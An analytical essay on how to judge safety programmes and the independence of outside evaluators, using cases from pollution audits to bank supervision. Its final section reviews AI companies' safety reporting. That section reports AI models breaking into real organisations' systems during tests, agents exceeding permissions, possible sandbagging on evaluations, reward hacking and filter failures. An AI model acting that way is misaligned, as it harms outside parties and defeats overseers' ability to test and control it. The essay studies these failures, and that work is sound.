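A manager can fairly object that a trial measures the average effect of someone else's programme. Jones and colleagues accept that wellness programmes vary considerably and that one that attracted different people might do better. A programme can also benefit a small group without changing the average much. Miller (2021), in *Study Stokes Fresh Scrutiny of Wellness Programs' Value*, mentions other research in which help with chronic conditions led to lasting improvements in health.

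The Illinois and BJ's trials tested different programmes, one on university employees and the other on retail workers, and neither found a significant effect on medical spending or absence. An employer with a similar programme needs a specific reason to expect better results. One such reason would be unusually high participation among people with large medical bills, which the employer could check in its own records.

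A company can also run its own trial, as UC San Diego Health did as part of its effort to improve its training. If everyone must eventually receive the programme, the company can randomise the order in which groups start and compare those that have started with those still waiting. Researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial.

*Effectiveness and Cost-benefit Evaluation of a Comprehensive Workers' Health Surveillance Program* reports a trial with 305 workers at a Dutch meat processor between 2012 and 2015. The odds of sickness absence were 40 per cent higher with the programme than without it. Productivity and the ability to work were lower, and the employer's costs rose. The researchers could not adjust for other influences in the last two periods, so the programme may not have caused these results. The company still learned that the expected benefits of its own programme had not appeared,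 which it could not have learned from a published average.

Small firms often have too few employees for this kind of comparison. Ho and colleagues calculated that a 90 per cent chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference in click rates requires about 2,100 employees in each of two groups. A firm with 200 staff would do better to use evidence from elsewhere.

### Choosing a method for the harm

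Randomised trials suit frequent harms that a company can count equally well in both groups, such as sick days, minor injuries or clicks on fake emails. For serious injuries, pooled records from many matched workplaces are more promising.

Even pooled records contain too few refinery explosions to show whether a programme prevents them. A company can instead test the barriers that should prevent an explosion, for example by sending a false high reading to a tank's alarm and checking whether the alarm sounds and operators stop the flow. If all of 60 independent tests succeed, the company can use the rule of three to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 5 per cent. The tests cover only the failures that somebody thought to simulate, and a barrier that works in calm conditions may still fail during a chaotic restart.

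Hidden harms such as bribery need a different method, because a rise in reports after training would be as ambiguous as a rise in hotline calls. The scanner company could avoid this ambiguity by combining a trial with a planted test. It would train a random half of its sales staff, then have people posing as hospital officials ask 100 trained and 100 untrained employees for a "consulting fee".

Suppose 45 of 100 trained employees report a planted request for a bribe, compared with 30 of 100 untrained employees. The difference is 15 percentage points, with a 95 per cent range of about 2 to 28. Both groups received the same number of requests, so the difference reflects how they responded. A saleswoman who reports a stranger may still pay an official she has known for ten years, and the test will miss this unless the planted requests come through contacts she already trusts.

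## What makes an outside evaluator reliable

A sound method can still give a false result if the person applying it gains from a favourable one. Proving this is difficult because someone without that incentive has to repeat the measurement. Researchers did such repeat measurements to check the work of pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat requires its more polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. The plant chooses an auditor and pays the fee. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gas, and sends the readings to the plant and the state regulator.

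Under the system's rules, no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant. At the lower price, some auditors probably never took the readings they reported.

*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 plants. The researchers worked with the regulator to move a random half of the plants to a new system. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the readings. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors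 earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The engineers also repeated readings at plants that had stayed in the old system. Auditors there had reported 7 per cent of particulate (dust and soot) readings as above the legal limit, but the engineers found 59 per cent above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particulate readings lay just under the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut false reports by about 80 per cent.

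Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution under the new one. The result therefore cannot be due to more honest auditors joining the new system.

The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average than at the others. A few very dirty plants account for part of this, and capping the most extreme 1 per cent of readings reduces the effect to 0.11. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the improvement came almost entirely from the worst polluters, which were the most likely to face severe penalties if their pollution was accurately reported. The regulator issued a closure warning or cut the power supply less than 10 per cent of the time when a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, compared with more than 70 per cent when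 a plant was at over ten times the limit.

The experiment cannot show which change mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all the changes together. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors with a reputation for leniency would win business even with repeat readings. If the researchers assigned auditors but the fee stayed at 24,000 rupees, auditors could not afford to do the work.

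Some separate evidence suggests that the bonus had an effect. Reported pollution at plants in the new system had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. This is weaker evidence than the randomised comparison because something else could have changed at the same time.

In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired its auditor directly. India has since adopted national rules that include random allocation of auditors, as Govindarajan explains in *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*. According to a critique with the same title on the blog Law and Other Things, gaps in transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

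### Auditors of supplier factories

Clothing and toy brands hire auditors to check whether their suppliers' factories follow a code of conduct on matters such as wages, working hours and fire exits. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits, all by one large auditing firm, at nearly 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. It compared audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories cannot explain its results. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations.

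| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations recorded |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent pays, instead of the brand | 8% fewer |
| The team includes someone who has audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The best-trained member has taken one more auditing course | 2% more |
| The team has both men and women, instead of only men | 7% more |
| The visit is unannounced | About 0.2 more, which could be chance |

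All-female teams recorded more violations than all-male ones. Teams with longer-serving auditors also recorded more, though each extra year of service added less than the one before. A graduate degree made no detectable difference, so training in how to audit seems to matter more than general education.

Short and colleagues allowed for the number of earlier audits, so factory improvements between visits do not fully explain the lower count for returning auditors. Returning auditors may look for the problems they found last time, or they may have become friendly with the managers.

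Nobody repeated these audits, so a higher count could mean a more accurate auditor or a fussier one. The choice of who paid was not random either, although interviews suggested that brands did not base it on a factory's record. The 8 per cent difference is far smaller than the distortion in Gujarat, possibly because brands usually decided who would pay, so a paying supplier had less power over the auditor than a plant in Gujarat did.

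A small average difference can still hide disastrous errors. Short and colleagues cite a factory in Pakistan that auditors certified in 2012 as meeting a respected standard for working conditions. Weeks later, a fire killed hundreds of workers there, some trapped behind locked emergency exits and barred windows.

### The Brumadinho dam

On 25 January 2019, a dam at an iron ore mine near Brumadinho in Brazil suddenly failed, killing nearly 300 people. The dam held back tailings, the wet waste left after miners extract the ore. *Report of the Expert Panel on the Technical Causes of the Failure* (Robertson, de Melo and colleagues, 2019) puts the time at about 12.28 p.m. and describes a mudflow that travelled rapidly downstream.

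The mine belonged to the Brazilian company Vale. Four months earlier, the German testing company TÜV SÜD had certified the dam as sound in a report that Vale had commissioned. The report made 17 recommendations and noted cracks in the drainage channels, according to Engineering News' *Audit of burst Brazil dam found issues with drainage, monitoring*. Vale said afterwards that it had followed the recommendations.

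The certificate depended on a safety factor, which is the strength of a dam divided by the load on it. At 1.0 the dam is on the point of failing. World Mine Tailings Failures' *Corrego Feijao Safety Audit Summary* (2019) translates the passage in which the auditors concluded that the dam was stable against liquefaction, a sudden loss of strength that makes wet tailings flow like a liquid. They accepted a factor above 1.05, arguing that this margin covered possible error in the method of calculation. But they had used average values for the strength of the tailings, and a 5 per cent margin leaves little allowance for weaker layers.

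*Brazil dam* (Hill, 2019) reports that TÜV SÜD employees had known about liquefaction at the dam for around a year, according to emails seized by investigators. Their analyses at first put the dam below the safety level required for certification. Investigators concluded that the company got around this shortfall by changing how it certified the dam and attaching conditions to the certificate.

Vale had several kinds of influence over its external auditor, TÜV SÜD. A TÜV SÜD engineer said he had felt pressured by Vale employees to certify the dam, Reuters reported. Prosecutors said Vale had fired another inspection firm for refusing to certify it, according to a headline in Insurance Journal (2019). TÜV SÜD also worked as a consultant for Vale while auditing it. Brasil de Fato quotes a forensic report that concluded both companies knew the dam was only marginally stable.

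Two days before the collapse, Vale, TÜV SÜD and a third firm exchanged emails about instruments on the dam that seemed not to be working. A committee Vale set up after the disaster found that the company had known of safety problems as early as 2003, as Jasi reports in *Vale knew Brazil dam was unstable more than a decade before collapse*. The committee also found that Vale knew a collapse could kill many people and did too little to limit the harm.

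In September 2019, police said they had enough evidence to charge seven Vale employees and six TÜV SÜD employees over false information used in the certification, according to the International Business Times article *Brazil's Vale Failed To Report Dam Defects That Could Have Avoided Tragedy*. State prosecutors charged 16 people with homicide in January 2020, and in 2021 Vale agreed to pay about 37.7 billion reais (about $7 billion) in a settlement with the authorities.

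These penalties came too late to help the auditors resist pressure to sign. An engineer who refused in 2018 could expect his firm to lose a client, while signing would not hurt the firm unless the dam failed. Technical skill was not enough to protect the people downstream, since TÜV SÜD's own calculations had revealed the problem.

### Financial auditors and their inspectors

Companies listed on American stock exchanges also choose and pay their own auditors. After the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, Congress left that arrangement in place but passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which limits the other services an auditor may sell to a client. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned more from Enron for other work than for the audit. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, had argued for making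 companies change auditors periodically, but Congress did not require it.

The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to check the auditors. Its inspectors examine a selection of each firm's audits and assess whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. They inspect the largest firms every year and must publish a report on each.

The PCAOB's most serious inspection finding is that an auditor lacked sufficient evidence to support its opinion. Among the Big Four firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), the share of inspected audits with this deficiency was 12 per cent in 2020, 16 per cent in 2021, 26 per cent in both 2022 and 2023, and 20 per cent in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*. In 2025 it fell to 8 per cent. *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit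 Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026) gives rates of 5 per cent for Deloitte and EY, 9 per cent for PwC and 13 per cent for KPMG. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34 and 33 per cent.

George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, doubts that audits improved so much in a year. In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he puts the odds of a fall this large happening by chance at 1 in 14,000. He notes that the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. EY's rate fell from 37 per cent in 2023 to 5 per cent in 2025, and the board's new chair used to work at EY. Kramer suspects that the board or the SEC removed findings that inspectors had proposed, but admits this is speculation.

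The longer record makes the 8 per cent less surprising than Kramer suggests, because his trend begins in 2022, when the rate peaked. Inspectors also choose which audits to examine, and they may have chosen differently in 2025. But the law keeps draft reports and firms' objections to them secret, so an outsider cannot tell whether the auditors improved or the inspectors became more lenient.

Even an accurate deficiency rate measures the quality of the auditor's work more than the harm to investors. The PCAOB (2026) found such a deficiency in 3 of the 64 Deloitte audits it reviewed, but explains that this does not necessarily mean the client's accounts were wrong. The Center for Audit Quality, the audit profession's own association, also cautions in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that inspections are not a comprehensive assessment of a firm.

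### Examiners inside banks

American bank supervisors station teams of examiners at the largest banks. These examiners can read internal records and question staff throughout the year, so they may notice a problem that a visiting auditor would miss. The AI company Anthropic has compared its arrangement for outside evaluators to bank supervision.

A bank cannot hire or dismiss its examiners, but it has sometimes been able to choose between regulators. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide changed its legal form and moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, an agency that depended on fees from the firms it supervised. Countrywide came close to failing within a year, and Congress later abolished the agency.

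Working alongside bankers every day can also make examiners less critical. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision. Staff told him that colleagues deferred too readily to the banks, and one said he had seen this within three weeks of starting work. In 2014 a former examiner, Carmen Segarra, released recordings she had secretly made while examining Goldman Sachs. She said the New York Fed had dismissed her for refusing to soften a finding. The Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit.

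These accounts come from a few people and cannot show how common the problem is. *Inconsistent Regulators*, a 2014 study by Sumit Agarwal and colleagues, is broader. Many state-chartered banks alternate between federal and state examiners on a fixed schedule, so the study could compare how both treated the same bank. Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners did. The study linked the states' leniency to concern for the local economy and, to some extent, to fewer resources. It found no support for the idea that examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks.

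Close supervision can still do good. Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser found in 2020 that banks which received more attention from supervisors held less risky loans than similar banks, without growing more slowly or earning less. Supervisors can keep the benefit of access and limit familiarity by rotating examiners between banks and having off-site staff review their conclusions.

### Peer review among nuclear operators

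After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Its teams include experienced staff from other operators. They spend about two weeks watching people work, then grade the plant and discuss its weaknesses with management. INPO does not publish the grades or reports.

Although nuclear plant operators fund INPO, which would normally be a reason for suspicion, each has a strong interest in its competitors' safety, because a serious accident at one plant could turn the public against them all. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about the industry *Hostages of Each Other* for this reason. The operators' mutual insurer also takes INPO's grades into account when it sets premiums.

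The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows the limits of private criticism. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years, but the owner did not correct the problems. In 1987 the public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a damning assessment, and the owner's most senior executives soon left.

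American reactors have far fewer emergency shutdowns than they did in 1980, but it is hard to know how much of this is due to INPO. The public regulator also tightened its rules over the same period and keeps inspectors at every plant. No comparable group of American reactors went without peer review.

### Random inspections in California

California provides better evidence that outside checks can reduce harm. From 1996 to 2006, the state's workplace safety agency randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

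Injuries fell by 9.4 per cent at the inspected firms relative to the others, with a 95 per cent range of about 2 to 16 per cent (converted from the published logarithmic scale). The cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent. Levine and colleagues found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales or were more likely to close.

Levine (2012) told Congress that the team had used insurance claims instead of the firms' own injury logs because inspectors often order a firm to keep better records. Its logs can then show more injuries after an inspection even if the workplace has become safer. The reduction in injuries appeared to last at least five years.

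Levine also warned against judging voluntary schemes by their members' records. Members of a federal scheme for employers with good safety programmes have injury rates far below their industry average, but employers need a low rate to join and stay in, so selection bias alone could explain the difference.

The California inspectors worked for the state and could order changes and issue fines. The study is therefore good evidence for inspections with legal force at small, hazardous workplaces, but much weaker evidence for a private reviewer whose advice a company can ignore.

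### Six conditions

An evaluator's independence depends on how it is selected and paid, what it can access, and whether it has the right to publish. A reliable evaluation also requires that someone check the evaluator's work and that bad findings have consequences.

| Condition | Gujarat's new system | Financial audit | Bank examination | Nuclear peer review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the evaluator | Researchers, by lot | The company | The supervisor | INPO |
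| Who pays | A central fund, at a fixed rate | The company | Depends on the agency; some charge banks fees | The operators jointly |
| What the evaluator may see | The plant and its emissions | Accounts, records and staff | Most internal records, all year | The plant and staff at work |
| Who checks the evaluator | Engineers who repeat readings | The PCAOB | Mainly the agency itself | No regular public check |
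| Who may publish | Reports go to the regulator | The auditor's opinion is public | Findings are mostly secret | Reports and grades are secret |
| What follows a bad finding | Fixes, warnings or closure | Loss of investors' trust | Orders, fines or limits on business | Peer pressure and higher premiums |

The company should not be able to choose an evaluator for leniency or dismiss one for an unfavourable report. The researchers in Gujarat chose auditors by lottery, but a regulator or an independent body could also make the choice. The results on auditor training suggest that evaluators also need suitable skills.

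The evaluator's fee should be high enough to cover the work and should not depend on the findings. The company can pay it through a fund that the company does not control. The evaluator should not also be hoping to sell the company consulting services, because an honest report could then lose it that work too.

**Access.** The evaluator should decide what to examine and have access to the source of the data. A plant that knows when the auditor is coming can run its filters only on that day. An evaluator who sees only documents the company has selected may miss problems even if the report is honest.

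Someone else should repeat part of the evaluator's work without warning. The Gujarat engineers could do this easily because pollution is measurable, but a judgement about management is harder to repeat. The checkers also need protection from pressure, or doubts like those about the PCAOB will follow.

The evaluator should be able to publish its main conclusions without the company's approval. The company can correct errors and ask the evaluator to remove real secrets, but someone independent should settle disputes over what to remove.

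An accurate report may change nothing if nobody has to act on it, so a bad finding should lead to a correction, a restriction or a penalty. In Gujarat, more accurate reports reduced pollution mainly at the plants that risked the harshest penalties.

No experiment has tested all six separately, so their relative importance is uncertain. Some may partly make up for the absence of others. American law, for example, lets companies pay their auditors and relies on public inspection to keep those auditors honest.

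### Secrecy and frankness

The conflict between access and publication is hard to resolve. An engineer may tell a visiting colleague about a near miss but say nothing if the story could appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. A company may also refuse to open its systems to someone who can publish whatever they find. The case for confidential review is that the reviewer learns more and can help correct more problems.

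The number of problems a review corrects depends on two things:

problems corrected = problems found × share corrected

Suppose a confidential review finds 30 problems at a plant and management corrects half of them, or 15. A public review finds only 20 because staff are more guarded, but embarrassment leads management to correct 80 per cent, or 16. The two reviews are about equally useful to the plant. If an insurer or regulator can press management to correct 70 per cent of the problems found in confidence, the confidential review is more useful, because 21 problems are corrected.

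Nuclear peer review had a regulator, an insurer and worried competitors behind it, and INPO's private warnings still failed at Peach Bottom for years. A company that submits to confidential review without such pressure has less reason to act on the findings. Confidential findings also don't help customers, neighbours or investors judge the danger for themselves.

Delayed publication can preserve some frankness. The PCAOB keeps its criticisms of an audit firm's quality controls secret for 12 months and publishes them if the firm has not addressed them to the board's satisfaction by then. In March it published its criticisms of a firm that had missed the deadline (PCAOB, 2026). The rule gives a company a reason to cooperate, because it can avoid publicity by fixing the problem.

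The drawback is that the public never learns about problems that firms fix in time, or about those that the board wrongly accepts as fixed. An evaluator could partly address this by publishing the number and severity of the problems found, the share corrected and the tests used to confirm the corrections, while keeping staff names and technical details private.

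## How AI companies assess their own safety programmes

AI companies write most of the public evidence about their own safety programmes. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, and each reports test results for its major models in documents called system cards or model cards. Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months. Outsiders can learn a lot from these documents about what the models can do and which precautions the companies take, but far less about how much harm the precautions prevent.

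### Frameworks, model reports and risk reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect on 8 July, matches precautions to levels of dangerous capability. For a model that could significantly help someone with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon, Anthropic plans to filter conversations, limit who may use the model without the filters, and pay outsiders to look for ways around them. The policy separately lists more demanding measures that Anthropic recommends to the whole industry but does not commit to taking alone. Anthropic could therefore keep all its commitments without meeting its own recommendations for the industry.

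Anthropic must describe the threats, its test results and its safeguards in a risk report, and estimate the remaining risk. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic bases its case on eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that its safeguards would probably limit catastrophic harm.

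A low remaining risk does not by itself show that the safeguards work, since the models may be unable to do much harm covertly.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels of dangerous capability, "High" and "Critical", and requires stronger safeguards at the higher one. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for similar dangers. Both companies report how new models performed in tests for those dangers.

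| Document | What the company reports | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks of all three companies | Thresholds, planned safeguards, who decides | Rules, with no results |
| System cards and model cards of all three | What a model can do, which tests staff ran, how some safeguards performed | Mostly activity, some evidence of effect |
| Anthropic's risk reports | Threats, safeguards, departures from earlier practice, remaining risk | Activity, some adherence to rules, some evidence of effect |
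| Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap | Safety goals with target dates, and whether the company met them | Mostly activity |

One goal on Anthropic's roadmap was to have an internal method of finding jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model past its safeguards, that was at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to find them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company compared an automated system with the outsiders' searches from April to September 2026 and declared the goal met in October, ahead of the January 2027 target. This comparison is better evidence than a count of tests, but Anthropic judged its own result, and finding a weakness is only useful if someone fixes it.

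Tests are also less useful if the model can recognise them. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic thinks its models may notice tests more often than researchers believe, and that a model could deliberately underperform. Similarly, a polluting plant might run its filters only on the day of an audit. More realistic tests would help, but Anthropic accepts that its methods for measuring whether a model has noticed a test are imperfect.

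### Who checks compliance with the rules

Anthropic's own experts draft each risk report, and other staff criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then approve it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee the company's public mission, normally receive the report only after that. But both must also approve it if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk other developers already create.

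OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group that makes recommendations to the company's leaders, and a board committee that oversees safety. Google DeepMind refers decisions to internal councils. These arrangements give people inside these companies a chance to object, but outsiders rarely learn how often anyone objected or whether an objection changed a decision.

Staff can also report breaches of the rules. Anthropic promises to investigate these reports and update its board on them every quarter. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) notes that OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy in 2024, while Google DeepMind had published nothing or only fragments. AIWI, which campaigns for AI companies to publish these policies, also wants them to release the number of reports, the share made anonymously and the rate of retaliation. Those figures would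 give some idea of whether staff trust the reporting process, which the policy alone cannot show.

Anthropic checked its own compliance with its safety policy and in October 2024 disclosed four failures to follow it during the policy's first year. For example, it finished one set of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. Anthropic judged that none of the four posed more than minimal risk. It also extended the interval between tests from three months to six, which it said would avoid rushed work.

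A company's record of compliance can improve because its conduct gets better or because its rules get looser. In May 2026 Anthropic changed its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. A model met the old threshold if it could significantly help attackers, but meets the new one only if it can replace scarce human experts, according to iXBT's *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026). Anthropic says the new threshold follows the actual danger more closely. The change may have been sensible, but it also made the rule easier to follow, and a reviewer who only checks compliance would have to accept either version.

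The policy also commits Anthropic to an outside review, about once a year, of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Whether such a review has taken place is unclear. Anthropic's public log of changes to the policy mentioned none up to late May 2026. AIWI refers to a review with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, but does not explain what it covered. METR has since examined parts of Anthropic's risk reports. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's argument about risk, not its compliance with the policy.

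### Scores based on public documents

Some outsiders grade AI companies without needing their permission. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, released its latest *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. The institute collected public material on nine companies and sent them a survey, and seven volunteer experts then graded the companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The grades follow the American scale, on which an A is worth 4.0 and a C 2.0.

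| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | F | D |
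| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | D- |

The table omits two areas, current harms and governance. "Existential safety" covers preparation for AI that could threaten all of humanity, and the reviewers judged even the leading companies' efforts there "entirely inadequate". They also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier pledges to pause if their models came close to certain dangers.

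Large gaps between companies are more informative than small ones. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C, but its score is only 0.02 below the C+ boundary. Different reviewers could easily have kept it at C+, but they would be unlikely to put Mistral ahead of Anthropic.

The grades depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, and every company scored at least as well in that area as in risk assessment. Reviewers could give little credit to a company that had strong safeguards but published little about them. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores do not certify how safely models perform in use.

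*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) uses a detailed scoring scheme to assess whether public evidence shows that leading AI companies kept the eight voluntary commitments they made to the US government in 2023. The commitments covered subjects such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent.

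This compliance review was conducted from outside the companies and treated undisclosed measures as absent. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero for protecting their model weights. Some may have had poor security, while others may have had good reasons not to describe their defences to potential thieves. The score does not distinguish between these cases. Wang and colleagues partly blame the commitments themselves, which were often vaguely worded and had no system for monitoring whether companies kept them.

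Penalising silence is still reasonable if the aim is to push companies towards disclosure, but it becomes a problem when readers treat the score as a measure of safety. OpenAI scored 83 per cent because it published evidence that it had done most of what it promised, but the following year its agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### How often safeguards catch the problem

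AI companies publish some detection rates. In early 2025 Anthropic tested new filters on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts. The filters cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. Most evidence about safety programmes lacks this kind of comparison between results with and without the safeguard, but the test covered only attacks that Anthropic had generated itself. In a public challenge soon afterwards, four participants got through every level.

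OpenAI reported the same year that a monitor would have blocked 98.7 per cent of the dangerous biological conversations its testers had produced. The test did not account for people who rephrase a request after a refusal, as a determined attacker would.

Figures like these apply only to conversations that pass through the filter:

share of dangerous requests blocked = share that reach the filter × share of those that it blocks

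If a fifth of dangerous requests bypass a filter that blocks 95 per cent of what reaches it, the filter blocks only 76 per cent of the total (0.8 × 0.95). Requests could bypass Anthropic's biological weapons filters from May 2025 to April 2026. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* describes how a setting meant for internal use switched off these filters on the platforms where contractors rated the models' answers. About 50,000 contractors had access, and some 133 million exchanges went through unfiltered. The setting also switched off the logging of alerts, so no alerts reached the people who might have noticed the problem.

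Anthropic later had its model Claude Sonnet 5 search all the exchanges. It flagged 1,197, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly malicious use, only a few conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful purposes. This result is less reassuring if Claude Sonnet 5 was likely to miss dangerous exchanges.

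Anthropic's February risk report, published during those eleven months, did not consider the contractor platforms as a source of risk, iXBT notes. Anthropic's confidence had rested on safeguards that it had tested carefully in one place but had not checked in another. After discovering the gap, it raised its estimate of the risk from chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to low but not negligible, and said that other unknown problems were now more likely.

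### Breaches during Anthropic's own tests

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests dating back to April. The models were supposed to attack simulated targets in an environment without internet access, but a configuration error left the environment, which an outside company had built, connected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* explains that staff found the breaches by searching old records after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

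The search covered about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did, but it missed some in which the model had internet access. Staff came across these in August while collecting transcripts to give to METR, and found a fourth breach, from January, among them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) then describes a much wider search, in which software scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million to Claude for closer review. The wider search found the four known breaches again and no others as serious.

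The wider search is good evidence that there were not dozens more breaches, but it is weaker evidence than its size suggests. The four known breaches served as an unplanned test of the search, which found them all, but a search that detects only 47 per cent of breaches would still find all four about one time in twenty. Staff also knew what those breaches looked like, and all four came from tests built by the same outside company, so a different kind of breach might have been harder to spot.

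The breach rate also depends on which transcripts are counted. Four breaches in 481 million transcripts is one in 120 million, but in most of those transcripts the model may have had no chance to attack anyone. The first search covered transcripts in which Anthropic believed the model could have reached the internet, and the rate there was three in 141,000, or one in 47,000.

Together, these accounts show how long some of Anthropic's failures lasted before anyone noticed:

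| Failure | Time before Anthropic noticed | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons filters off on contractor platforms | About 11 months | Anthropic found it in April 2026 |
| Contractors obtained a key to an unreleased model | Several weeks | Someone outside the company reported it |
| Breaches of three organisations | Up to three or four months | Review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
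| Breach of a fourth organisation | About seven months | Staff were preparing records for METR |

Events outside the company prompted the discovery in three of the four cases. Clubic reports that Anthropic cut off the contractors' access to the unreleased model within ninety minutes of hearing about it. The access had already lasted for weeks, so a company that published only its response time in such a case would look better than it should.

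Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the breaches to poor operational security and two faults in the models, including a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic has since added a system that blocks suspicious actions and alerts staff, according to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*. Anthropic also has models try to break out of the test environment to check the new barriers.

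ITmedia reports that in April Anthropic froze changes to its training environments (the tasks a model practises on) for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of those in use. Some tasks were broken, and others let the model earn a reward by cheating.

Anthropic has published missed cases, dates of discovery and at least one defect rate, but mostly in accounts of particular failures. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI nor Google DeepMind seems to publish such figures as a regular series with a fixed definition, so outsiders cannot use them to tell whether Anthropic finds problems faster than it did a year ago, or how it compares with the other two companies.

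### What a single incident can show

A breach proves that a safeguard can fail, but the details do not always show which part failed. OpenAI was slow to report that one of its agents had gained access to an Australian government portal. A late report can mean that monitoring missed the access, staff took a long time to understand it, or they understood it and did not pass it on. Each fault needs a different remedy, and the delay alone is not enough to identify which one occurred.

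Internal checks have also stopped a release. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests. OpenAI presumably expected the launch to make money, so its decision is hard to explain if the tests were only for show.

But one stopped release says little about how many dangerous models the same check would let through. Suppose a company develops ten models that it ought not to release, and its check catches each with a probability of only 10 per cent. The chance that it stops at least one is:

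1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

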